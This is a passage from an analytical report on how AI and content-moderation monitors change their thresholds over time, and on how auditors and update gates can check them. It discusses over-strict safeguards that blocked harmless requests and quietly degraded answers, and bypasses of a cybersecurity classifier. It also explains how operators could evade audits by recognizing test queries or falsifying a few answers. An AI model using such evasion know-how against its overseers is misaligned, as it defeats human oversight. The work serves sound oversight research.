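Meta gave a different reason. According to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, a spokesperson said more comments from Palestinians broke the company's rules. This could justify a lower T even if neither mistake had become more serious, because a classifier tuned on ordinary traffic underestimates the chance of harm when harm becomes more common. But the increase would have to be large. For a comment that scores 25% to have a real 80% chance of breaking the rules, the overall odds of a violation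 must be 12 times as high as in the tuning traffic. A rise from 1% of comments to 11% would be enough. The press accounts give no figures for the actual rise.

Both calculations also assume that the scores are equally reliable in every language. Schechner and colleagues reported that Meta's tools had performed poorly on the Palestinian dialect of Arabic, so the company may have set its lowest threshold where its scores were least reliable.

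### The Oversight Board's decisions

In December 2023, the Oversight Board, an independent body whose rulings on individual posts bind Meta, decided two cases from the conflict. It confirmed that Meta had lowered the thresholds for automatically removing posts under its rules on graphic content, hate speech, incitement and bullying. The changes covered posts from Israel and Gaza in all languages. The Board gave no percentages, and the newspaper's figures were for hidden comments, so they may not apply to removed posts.

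The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision concerned an Instagram video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near a hospital in Gaza. Meta's software removed the video and then rejected the user's appeal. After the Board chose the case, Meta concluded that the removal was a mistake and restored the video with a warning screen.

The Board thought the lower threshold may have contributed to the mistake. However, Meta had automatically rejected the appeal because the classifier's score indicated high confidence, so the old threshold might have led to the same removal. The automatic appeal is also a problem, because if Meta had used appeal results to update the classifier, it would have counted this removal as correct with only another automated score to confirm it.

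The Board accepted that a crisis can justify exceptional measures if they are temporary and proportionate, but not that safety concerns justify leaning toward removal when a graphic post condemns possible war crimes or raises awareness of them. It also noted that by November, when the user posted the video, attackers were no longer broadcasting their violence as they had on October 7. Journalists had limited access to Gaza, so posts from people there had become more valuable.

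Meta had called the lower thresholds temporary, but it had not restored the old ones by December 11, 65 days after the attack. The Board's ruling did not lead to an end date. PBS quoted Meta as saying there would be no further updates to the case because the Board had made no recommendations. Meta later marked as complete a separate Board recommendation to explain how it sets thresholds, but that recommendation did not cover the values in force at a particular time.

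In the other case, described in the Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel* decision, Meta removed copies of a video of a woman being kidnapped because of a written rule, not a lowered threshold. The rule banned images of terrorist attacks on visible victims. Families then began sharing such videos to draw attention to the hostages. Around October 20, Meta began to allow them from selected accounts that received extra review, and on November 16 it allowed them from all accounts. It didn't announce the change until December 5. The Board approved of the exception but found that Meta should have acted sooner.

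### Meta's higher thresholds in 2025

In January 2025, Meta announced changes intended to allow more speech and reduce mistakes. It estimated that one or two of every ten removals the previous month might have been wrong. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company then raised the thresholds of its automated systems, required several layers of review for some removals and turned off systems that made too many mistakes. It also began to rely more on user reports for less serious violations.

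Meta reported that mistakes in the United States fell by half between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of the first quarter of 2025. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75% by the second quarter. But removals also fell, by as much as 50%, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. A company can halve its mistakes by removing half as many posts, without becoming more accurate. If 150 of 1,000 removals are wrong, cutting removals to 500 at the same accuracy avoids 75 mistakes but leaves up 425 posts that break the rules.

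Precision, the share of removals that are correct, is a better measure of accuracy. The estimate for December 2024 implies a precision of 80% to 90%. In the third quarter of 2025, global precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). By mid-2026 it was about 91% and 92%, respectively. Accuracy probably improved, but by less than the fall in mistakes suggests. If precision rose from 85% to 91%, a 75% fall in mistakes would also require a 58% fall in total removals. This comparison is rough because the 75% figure covers only the United States.

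Neither number measures what Meta missed. For that, it publishes prevalence, the estimated percentage of views that go to content that breaks the rules. Meta argued as early as 2021, in Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021), that prevalence was its most important measure. For most types of violation, Meta reported little change in 2025. The main exception was violent and graphic content on Facebook:

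| Quarter | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | Higher | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for reviewers |
| Late 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
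| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The first increase was only about two or three views in every 10,000, but that was a rise of 29% to 50%. Meta gave two causes and didn't estimate how much each contributed. For the second quarter, it named only its own changes as the cause, and it took steps to counter the increase, including better guidance for enforcement.

The table doesn't show that higher thresholds tripled the amount of violence people saw. Meta changed how reviewers labeled the samples behind these estimates in the third quarter of 2025, and that change may account for much of the jump. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) adds that later estimates would use AI tools, which could also make the 2026 figures harder to compare. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) attributes the latest rise to world events. Prevalence also depends on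 the rules, because a company that permits more kinds of posts will count fewer violations.

Outside commentators have been more critical, although they rely on Meta's own data. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* accused the company of presenting the results as a victory. Social Media Today argued that Meta was choosing to let through posts its systems could detect and counting the drop in restrictions as a success.

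### Complaints about Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with safeguards it knew were too strict, because it preferred an overly broad filter to a later release. In fewer than 5% of sessions, classifiers sent flagged requests, including most requests about biology and chemistry, to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic warned users that the safeguards would catch harmless requests and promised to reduce these false alarms.

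Complaints began immediately. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that the day after the release, the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch to the weaker model, but that it no longer did so when the article appeared. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy" (Fortune, 2026).

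There was also an outcry over a safeguard that made Fable 5 less helpful, without telling users, when they asked about developing advanced language models. The blogger Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's apology: "We made the wrong tradeoff". The company decided to tell users each time this safeguard took effect, but it continued to restrict the requests and did not change what the monitor flagged.

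An emergency then led Anthropic to tighten the safeguards. On June 12, the US government placed export controls on the model after learning of the bypass Amazon researchers had found. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. It restored access on July 1 with the stricter cybersecurity classifier.

Anthropic said the bypass posed little danger because several weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities. The company also said the bypass worked only on requests in what it calls the safety margin, which are probably harmless but blocked as a precaution. If this account is right, the classifier became stricter more because of the government's reaction than because of any new evidence of harm.

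Anthropic relaxed the safeguards later that summer. The August retraining cut the biology requests sent to the weaker model by 85% but left virology, toxicology and molecular design restricted. In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and told users of its programming tool, Claude Code, to expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) connected these changes to a major criticism from developers. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

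These percentages don't show how much more accurate the classifiers became, because a company can also reduce alarms by raising T or by permitting something it used to forbid. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes part of the 60% reduction to a policy change that lets users look for software vulnerabilities, though they still can't have the model write code to exploit them. In July, Anthropic had intended to block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models couldn't find.

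The same announcement describes the change as 60% fewer false positives. But if a request broke the August rules and the September rules allow it, blocking it in August was not a classifier error. In August, Anthropic said the 85% figure referred to all biology-related switches to the weaker model, but in September it said the figure referred to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine.

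Like the August announcement, the September one gives no miss rate. Anthropic commissioned outside tests of the new cybersecurity safeguards and reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. This is reassuring about the worst attacks, but outsiders still can't tell whether the classifier now misses more ordinary ones.

### Do emergencies tighten thresholds and complaints loosen them?

| Change | Direction | Trigger | Who decided | What became public | Reversed? |
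|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, October 2023 | Stricter | Surge in hateful and violent posts after an attack | Meta's managers | Threshold values, through the press | Not by December 11, 2023 |
| Meta, 2025 | More lenient | Wrongful removals and a wish to allow more speech | Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg | The policy, precision and prevalence, but no threshold values | Partly, through later steps against violent content |
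| Fable 5 cybersecurity, June 2026 | Stricter | Reported bypass and export controls | Anthropic, working with the US government | The change and its cost in false alarms, but no false-positive rate | Relaxed in September |
| Fable 5 biology and cybersecurity, August and September 2026 | More lenient | False alarms and customers' complaints | Anthropic | Reduction in interventions, but no miss rate | Biology change still in force in September |

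Several details don't fit the pattern the table seems to show, in which thresholds tighten in emergencies and loosen after complaints. Meta's employees objected to the lower thresholds in October 2023, and more than 90 human rights and civil society groups raised concerns about suppressed Palestinian content, yet the thresholds were still in place in December. Before users could complain, Anthropic had already promised to reduce false alarms, so complaints may have affected only how soon or how far it relaxed the safeguards. Meta also took steps against violent content in 2025 without an emergency, after its own measurements showed an increase.

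Complaints may have more effect when they come from customers who can easily leave. Anthropic's business users could switch to another company's model, while Palestinians who wanted to reach people on Instagram had to use Instagram. This is only a guess, and comparing two companies can't test it.

Three cases also can't show how common the pattern is. They attracted attention because the changes were large or controversial, while a company that keeps its threshold unchanged during a crisis gets no press coverage for doing so. Two of the cases come from the same company. Both companies also changed rules, review procedures or classifiers around the same time, so we can't isolate the effect of the threshold changes. Outsiders know the threshold values only for Meta in 2023, and don't know the false-positive or detection rates before and after any of the changes.

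### The case for responding to complaints

Adjusting a threshold in response to complaints can be justified, because false alarms harm people and ignoring the complaints would leave those mistakes in place. Meta was removing millions of posts and other items a day in December 2024. If one removal in ten was wrong, Meta made at least 200,000 mistakes a day. Human Rights Watch's *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023) described the suppression of posts supporting Palestinians as systemic censorship. The Oversight Board warned that removing posts from a war zone can keep safety information from people there. Anthropic's early biology filter sent people with questions about symptoms or lab results to a weaker model. An overly strict cybersecurity filter can hinder the people who fix vulnerable software.

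Temporarily tightening thresholds can also be reasonable. Harmful posts may spread faster than reviewers can read them, and the Board acknowledged that lower thresholds helped Meta catch violations when review capacity was limited.

An automatic rule could turn these reasonable responses into a steady loss of detection. Users complain about false alarms every week, while most misses stay unknown until one causes a public incident. Suppose a rule on the imagined service raises T by 0.02 standard deviations a week in response to complaints and lowers it by 0.5 after each public incident. With the same bell-curve scores as before and an incident every 50 weeks, the detection rate would change as follows:

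| Time | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Start | 80% |
| Just before the first incident | 44% |
| Just after the first incident | 63% |
| Just before the second incident | 26% |
| Just after the second incident | 44% |

The monitor catches least just before each incident, and each correction reverses only half of the change in T since the previous correction. An incident every 25 weeks would be enough to stop the long-term decline in detection. The detection rate therefore depends on how often misses become public, not on how much harm they do. If the harm rarely became public, as with chatbot-written scams, T would keep rising.

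## What an auditor can establish about a monitor that keeps changing

Meta and Anthropic published few error rates for the changes they made, so outsiders can't judge those changes well. An auditor with full access could measure the error rates, but Ajarra and Basu (2026) write in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* that a comprehensive audit can take several months. A monitor that updates every night would go through about 90 versions during a three-month audit.

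Users may not notice such changes even when they are large. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored about 99,000 texts with the Perspective API, a service that scores comments for toxicity. Other researchers had scored the same texts before September 2020. By February 2023, the number rated toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, with the threshold still at 0.5. Anyone who compared a new score with a published one was therefore comparing results from two different versions of the monitor. The service's maintainers say they can't announce every update.

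An auditor of a monitor like this needs to answer four questions:

- Which version made this decision?
- Can someone reproduce the decision?
- Does last month's test result still hold?
- Who or what caused the change?

With good records, an auditor can answer most questions about a monitor that keeps changing. But checking whether an old test result still holds requires statistical testing, which can take a great many test cases.

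### How many test cases each version needs

If a monitor catches all of n independent harmful test cases, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its miss rate, p, at about 3/n. The rule comes from finding the value of p at which n catches in a row would have only a 5% chance:

$$
(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}
$$

Showing that the miss rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 cases with no misses. The yearly total depends on how often the monitor changes:

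| Updates | Versions a year | Fresh harmful cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 365 | about 110,000 |
| Weekly | 52 | about 15,600 |
| Monthly | 12 | about 3,600 |
| Quarterly | 4 | about 1,200 |

The hypothetical service receives 100 harmful requests a day, or 36,500 a year. Even if reviewers found every one, they would have only a third of the cases needed to test daily updates.

These totals are also underestimates. A monitor with a true miss rate of 0.5% would catch all 300 cases only 22% of the time, so a monitor well within the limit would usually fail the test. Allowing one miss raises the requirement to about 470 cases. The 95% confidence applies to each version separately, so if all 365 versions had a miss rate of exactly 1%, about 18 would pass by luck. To be 95% confident that no version above the limit passes all year, the auditor would need nearly 900 cases per version, or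 more than 320,000 a year.

### Why a reused test set flatters the monitor

An operator could save work by testing every version on the same 300 cases. This is safe only if the results never influence the updates.

Suppose a team builds 30 candidate updates, each with a true miss rate of 2%, and tests them all on those 300 cases. Each candidate misses six on average, but some miss fewer by chance. If their errors are independent, there is an 84% chance that at least one candidate misses no more than two. The team releases that one and reports a miss rate of 0.7% or less, although the update will still miss 2% of new cases. Real candidates make many of the same mistakes, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

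Developers can also end up using the test set to guide training. If an updated monitor fails because it missed requests written in cipher, they may add cipher examples to its training data until it passes.

Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, calculated how many labeled cases would make up for this. To measure a model's accuracy within a margin ε, with a chance of error of at most δ, their method needs

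$$
N = \frac{\ln K - \ln \delta}{2\varepsilon^2}
$$

K is the number of versions that the developers might submit. With a margin of one percentage point and 99.99% confidence, testing a single version (K = 1) requires about 46,000 cases. Testing 32 versions requires about 63,000 if the developers never see the results. If they learn after each test whether the version passed, they can adjust later versions in response. There are 2<sup>32</sup> possible sequences of 32 results, so K becomes 2<sup>32</sup> and the test requires about 157,000 cases.

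A team can also replace the test set as soon as one version passes. Each set then needs only 63,000 cases, because every result the developers can react to while using it is a failure. They can keep the old set for development, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends.

Few teams have test sets this large, especially in medicine. Feng, Pennello and colleagues, including staff of the US Food and Drug Administration, developed a method for smaller ones in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022). The developer learns only whether each update passed. The method limits the total chance of approving a bad update and divides that chance among the possible tests. When an update passes, that test's share goes to later tests. It also takes into account that successive versions tend to be similar. In experiments, the method approved substantially more good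 updates than earlier methods while keeping wrong approvals within the limit.

#### What a limit on change saves

If the old and new versions of a monitor mostly agree, comparing them takes much less work than testing the new one separately. Cases where they agree can't affect the difference in accuracy, so people need to label only the cases where they disagree. Renggli and colleagues found that if two versions differ on at most 10% of cases, about 2,200 labels are enough to measure the difference within one percentage point. On a test set that contains only harmful cases, this difference is the change in the detection rate.

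For a safety monitor, a limit on changed verdicts has to apply to harmful cases. On the imagined service, an update that changed only 0.1% of all verdicts would change 100 a day. Those could include the verdicts on all 80 harmful requests that the monitor now catches. Reviewers could read the 100 changed verdicts in under two hours, which would be safer than relying on the percentage.

The auditor's assurance weakens with each update because small changes add up. If the miss rate starts below 1% and each nightly update can raise it by up to 0.1 percentage points, the auditor can promise only that it is below 4% after 30 days.

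### What a log must hold to replay a decision

To replay a decision, an auditor has to load the monitor as it was at the time and run it on the same input.

| Record | Use to an auditor |
|---|---|
| Input, or its hash | Scoring the input again, or checking that a copy is genuine |
| Score | Comparing the original result with the replay |
| Threshold at that moment | Checking that the verdict followed from the score |
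| Version of the model and rules | Loading the right monitor |
| Feedback behind the latest update | Tracing a change to particular labels or reports |
| Approver, or the automatic rule that acted | Finding out who or what made the change |

A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a text. An auditor who has a copy of the text can check that it produces the same hash, but can't work backward from the hash to the text. If a log contains only hashes, an auditor can therefore replay the monitor's decisions only if someone else has kept the input. Anyone who sees the log could work out a short message by hashing likely ones until one matches, so the operator should include a secret key in the calculation.

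The input to a language-model guardrail can include earlier messages and written rules that software added to the prompt, as well as the user's latest message. LiSA, for example, looks up rules for each request, so the log would have to record which ones it found.

Even with a complete log, the replayed score may differ slightly from the original. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) explains that servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch can affect the result. Successive requests may also run on different hardware. If the threshold is 0.80 and the original score was 0.801, a replay might give 0.799 and reverse the verdict. The auditor therefore needs the original score and a measure of how much scores vary when the monitor and the input are unchanged.

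Storing old versions takes little disk space. At two bytes per parameter, Sangfor's 1.7-billion-parameter guardrail is 3.4 gigabytes, so a year of daily copies would fit on one ordinary hard drive.

An operator could alter the log afterwards. A common protection is to include in each entry the hash of the previous entry. Changing an old entry then changes every later hash, and an auditor who holds a recent hash will notice. The hashes don't stop an operator from writing a false entry in the first place.

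#### Privacy and deletion

The most useful log for an auditor is also the most intrusive, because replaying every decision requires the operator to keep every message, including the harmless ones. Users may also have a right to have their messages deleted. After a deletion, the auditor can still check that a score of 0.83 was above a threshold of 0.80, but not whether the monitor should have given the message that score.

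As a compromise, the operator can delete messages after a few weeks and keep the scores, thresholds, versions and hashes for longer. A user who appeals a refusal can then resubmit the message, and the hash confirms it is the same one. This helps users the monitor wrongly blocked but doesn't reveal harmful messages it missed. To study those, the operator would have to keep a random sample of full messages under strict access rules.

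Deleting feedback doesn't remove its influence from the weights if the operator has already trained the monitor on it. Retraining without that feedback removes the influence but produces a new monitor that needs its own tests. An attacker could also plant false reports and later request their deletion, which would destroy the evidence of poisoning.

### Detecting a change from outside

An outside auditor often has no log and can only send requests. Chauvin and colleagues found a very cheap way for such an auditor to detect that a language model has changed.

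A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, and it calculates a probability for each possible next token. Some services return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the answer. The auditor sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records these numbers. Because they fluctuate, the auditor repeats the request and compares the averages from two periods:

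$$
S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|
$$

Here m is the number of different tokens observed, and ā<sub>i</sub> is the average log probability of token i in the earlier period (1) or the later one (2). To find out whether S is unusually large, the auditor pools the replies from both periods, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups, and calculates S for each split. If very few random splits give an S as large as the original, the model has probably changed.

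The researchers tested this on five open models and 58 altered versions of each. Some alterations were tiny, such as one training step on a single example. With ten replies from each version, the method reached an AUROC of 0.915, where 1 means perfect separation of changed models from unchanged ones. A test with 100 algebra questions reached 0.878, and a comparison of written answers reached 0.670. At OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 with the new method, $332 with the algebra test, and $146 with the comparison of written answers.

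Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 model services from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with publicly available weights. They had no list of real changes to compare with, so they counted only very large jumps in S. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

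*Model Equality Testing* (2024) had a firmer reference point because Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models. In the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 services offering these models gave answers that differed from those produced by the published weights.

An auditor can use log probability tracking to establish that a model's outputs have changed, but not why, because new weights, different hardware and edited instructions can all change them. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on X with altered instructions. Rogue employees were later blamed for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third. An auditor would need internal records to confirm these explanations.

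The method also needs log probabilities, and only 23% of the services on OpenRouter, a large gateway to language models, returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) therefore studies the case of a user who sees only the written answers.

If a monitor returns its scores, an auditor could submit the same cases repeatedly and compare the scores, which would reveal a retrained scorer. This test would miss a moved threshold, because the scores would stay the same. To find the threshold, the auditor could submit cases with a range of scores and note the score at which alarms begin.

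### What an operator could hide

Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could recognize their test requests and answer them with the old model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) raises the same concern about any audit that uses unusual queries. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) analyzes a platform that shows the auditor a different model from the one its users get.

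Meta reportedly did something similar with its public library of advertisements. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads, ran the same searches itself and deleted the ads it found.

A few false answers can be enough to pass an audit. Godinot and colleagues show that in a fairness test with 200 cases per group, changing two answers hides a gap of one percentage point between two groups. Similarly, if a monitor misses six of 300 harmful cases, six false answers give it a perfect result.

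The proposed remedy hides the test cases from the operator. The auditor and operator first agree on a large pool of cases. The operator runs its model on the whole pool and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest of the answers, which commits the operator to those answers. The auditor then retrieves the answers to a random part of the pool without revealing which ones it retrieved. A dishonest operator therefore has to falsify answers across the whole pool. The auditor also knows the true answers to some cases, for example from using the public service as an ordinary customer, and a single mismatch exposes the fraud.

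In simulated audits, hiding the test cases roughly doubled the chance of catching an operator that concealed half of its unfairness. With 50 known answers, the chance rose from 68% to 90% in the most favorable case. In the least favorable case, a hate speech dataset with a small gap and a small minority group, it rose from 1.5% to 2.8%. The commitment covers only one version, so an adaptive monitor would need a new commitment after every update.

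### Thresholds, readable rules and retrained weights

Some kinds of update are much easier to audit than others.

| Question | Logged threshold | Readable rules | Retrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which version decided? | The value in force at that time | The stored rules and those found for the request | A stored copy of the weights |
| Can someone reproduce the decision? | Exactly, from the logged score | Usually, if a language model applies the rules | Usually, with small differences in the score |
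| Does the old result hold? | Recalculate it from stored scores | Retest, starting with cases the changed rule covers | Retest everything |
| What caused the change? | The formula and its inputs, or a named person | The reports or incident behind the rule | The training data as a whole |
| Can the operator undo one change? | Yes | Yes, by deleting the rule | Only by retraining or by restoring an old version |

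The threshold is the easiest part of a changing monitor to audit because moving it doesn't change the scores. An auditor who has the scores for a set of harmful cases can estimate the miss rate at any new threshold by counting how many cases score below it. By a standard result in statistics, about 18,400 cases are enough to estimate the miss rate at every threshold at once to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. The auditor then needs no new cases when the threshold changes, as long as the scorer and the attacks stay the same. If a formula moves the threshold after each complaint, the auditor can also recalculate every past threshold from the logged complaints.

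Readable rules make causes easier to trace, but an auditor can't reliably predict a rule's effects by reading it. In experiments by Noor and Jiang, an agent sometimes refused requests that its rule allowed. Deleting one rule can also change which other rules the software finds for a request.

When a monitor's weights are retrained, an auditor can't see what it learned from a particular example. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) concludes that a platform with a large enough model can always manipulate an audit that relies only on queries, without losing much accuracy. It recommends giving regulators more than query access.

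Ajarra and Basu studied whether an auditor could approve future updates in advance. In their framework, the operator declares which models it might switch to, and the auditor looks for those that would keep the same gap between two groups of people. The number of labeled cases the auditor needs grows with the logarithm of the number of permitted models, so going from 100 models to 10,000 takes only about 50% more cases. But if the permitted class is unlimited in complexity, no number of cases is enough. Real neural networks are finite, so this result doesn't strictly apply to them, but they could still require an impractical number of cases. An operator that wants advance approval therefore has to limit what its updates can do.

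### Is a frozen monitor easier to trust?

Freezing a monitor makes it easy to identify the version, replay its decisions and rule out updates as a cause of change. Its old test results still hold for the old test cases but may not describe current traffic. Piet and colleagues found that a frozen detector can fall behind new jailbreaks within months. A change to the underlying language model can also disrupt one suddenly. An auditor may therefore have better evidence about an adaptive monitor measured every week than about a frozen one certified a year ago.

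A monitor's changing thresholds are a reason to measure it continuously, which also works on frozen monitors. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent 3,121 Wikipedia pages to several systems. OpenAI's moderation service stayed constant between public updates, but GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60% within two weeks in 2025, without an announcement. That topic had about ten pages, so the change affected only a few.

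An auditor who repeats a measurement can also mistake random variation for a change in the monitor. When Dai and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 one page on anti-abortion movements 100 times, it refused 75 times. At that rate, two runs would give different results 38% of the time even if the model had not changed.

Repeatedly checking for a change also increases the risk of a false alarm. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that avoids this by working like a series of bets. The auditor starts with an imaginary $1 and bets, batch after batch, that the current model behaves differently from the certified one. If the behavior is the same, the chance of reaching $20 is at most 5%, however long the betting goes on. The auditor can therefore report a change as soon as the total reaches $20. In experiments on toxic language,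 the test usually detected altered models within 2,000 prompts, and often within hundreds. It can also tolerate small changes if the auditor chooses a limit in advance. But the operator has to keep the certified version running for comparison, and the test can't establish whether that version suits current traffic.

Measuring the miss rate directly requires fresh harmful cases. An auditor who tests a daily-updated monitor on ten new cases each day needs 3,650 a year, instead of the roughly 110,000 needed to test every version on 300. If the monitor catches all 300 cases in a month, the auditor can be 95% confident that its average miss rate over those 30 versions was below 1%. The auditor can be much less sure about any single version. A version that missed 20% of harmful cases would have an 89% chance of missing at least one of its ten, but a version that missed 5% would have only a 40%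 chance.

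## Tests and limits on each update

Audits find a bad version after it has gone into use. An operator can also try to stop one beforehand by requiring every change to pass an update gate and by limiting what any change can do. Software can then make some changes on its own, while others need a person's approval. The choice of which earlier version a new one must match is important.

### Small losses that add up

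Suppose a monitor catches 95% of attacks, and an update passes the gate if it lowers the detection rate by no more than one percentage point from the previous version. Twenty updates can each pass and together lower the rate to 75%. If the gate compares each update with the original monitor instead, the total loss can't exceed one point.

Sangfor's gate compares each new guardrail with the previous version. The new guardrail may lose up to five points of F1 on any earlier threat, so six rounds could in principle lower a threat's score by 30 points. In the six rounds that Ming and colleagues report, no threat's score fell more than 1.5 points below what it was when the guardrail first learned that threat. Retraining on old examples probably kept the declines small, since the gate would have allowed much larger ones.

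### Bio-creep in medical software

Drug researchers call this problem bio-creep. A new drug can win approval by being shown to be not much worse than an existing one. If each trial compares the new drug with the most recently approved one, the standard can drop a little each time.

In 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration proposed letting makers of medical software deploy changes under a plan it had already approved. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated rules that such a plan might contain. They tested the rules on programs that sorted patients into two groups, tracking the detection rate and the share of healthy patients correctly cleared. An update was acceptable if it improved at least one of these rates and lowered neither by more than five points. A developer could therefore improve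 one rate while lowering the other, and a series of such updates could leave both worse than at the start.

In one simulation, the proposed versions slowly got worse. Each was 2.5 points worse on one rate and 1.25 points better on the other, and the rate that worsened alternated. In another, the proposals improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between getting worse and getting better every ten rounds. The table shows averages over 50 runs. A bad approval is the approval of a version that was unacceptable compared with any version approved earlier, and the table gives the highest average number of these in any 15 rounds.

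| Approval policy | Slow decline: final detection rate | Slow decline: bad approvals | Rise and fall: final detection rate | Rise and fall: bad approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | 78.8% | 0 | 69.7% | 0 |
| Approve everything | No better than chance | Not reported | 71.1% | 15.0 |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 1.18 | 80.1% | 0.02 |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 0.06 | 74.9% | 6.3 |
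| Compare with every approved version (BAC) | 77.8% | 0 | 79.9% | 0 |
| The same, with rewards for improvement (BABR) | 77.7% | 0 | 79.9% | 0 |

Comparing each update with the latest version failed in the simulation of slow decline, as expected from the arithmetic. Comparing with the original failed in the other simulation because the approved version was already far better than the original when the proposals started getting worse. An update could be much worse than the approved version and still pass by beating the original. An operator who uses only this test can lose everything the monitor has gained since the start.

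BAC and BABR avoided both failures. BAC compares each proposal with every approved version, oldest first, and stops at the first failure. It also limits bad approvals that happen by chance to an average of 0.2 in any 15 rounds. Each test uses part of this error budget, and that part becomes available again once the test is more than 15 rounds old. BABR works similarly but gains extra budget whenever a version proves better than the previous benchmark.

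This caution slows good updates. When every proposal was four points better than the version in use, detection averaged 75.3% over the run with BAC and 79.0% when everything was approved. BAC also needs fairly stable conditions. In a simulation where the better of two versions kept changing, it ended with a detection rate of 63%, while the original version would have had 77%. Feng and colleagues conclude that automatic approval can't offer both speed and indefinite protection, and suggest that experts do a full review every couple of years.

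A safety monitor would also need a smaller margin for false alarms. On the imagined service with 100,000 requests a day, raising the false-positive rate by five percentage points would cause about 5,000 more false alarms a day.

### Telling real improvements from lucky ones

Some updates that pass a test are no better than the version they replace. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, measured how often this happens when a developer picks the best of several candidates and accepts any gain on the test data. Across five collections of datasets, 12.5% to 25.6% of the accepted updates did the same or worse on new data. Small gains were the least reliable. Between 38% and 64% of gains of half a point or less were false, compared with at most 4% of gains above two points.

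Sunaryono's gate selects an update using one part of the data and tests it on another. It accepts the update only if a cautious estimate of the gain exceeds a minimum. This cut false improvements to at most 1.7% of accepted updates, but such a gate also rejects real improvements that are too small to prove.

A test that is strict enough for one update may be too weak for a long series. If every proposed update is bad and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, solve this by making each test stricter than the last, with the allowed chance of error for update number r proportional to 1/r². The first update gets about 61% of the total allowed chance of error, the second 15% and the tenth 0.6%. These shares never add up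 to more than the total, so the chance of ever approving a bad version stays within a fixed limit however many updates follow.

Sun and colleagues tried this on AI agents that run statistical tests, such as whether two drug products are equivalent. The agents' rate of false claims was supposed to stay below 5%. Without the method, it reached 9.8% in one example and 18.3% in the other. With the method, it never exceeded 4.5%. The researchers could generate fresh test data for every update because a simulation can produce cases with known answers. A guardrail's operator can generate new versions of known attacks, but not attacks that nobody has thought of.

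Many teams release an update if they find no statistically significant decline, but *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) points out that this doesn't establish safety. An update can pass more easily on a smaller test set, because a real decline is less likely to be statistically significant. Suppose the old monitor catches 19 of 20 test cases in some category, and the new one catches only 15, all of which the old one also caught. Detection has fallen by 20 percentage points, yet a standard paired test gives a p-value of 0.125, which isn't significant.

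A safer gate keeps the current version unless tests show that the loss from an update is below a set tolerance in each category. With 20 cases per category, even a harmless update would rarely pass, so this gate needs far more test data.

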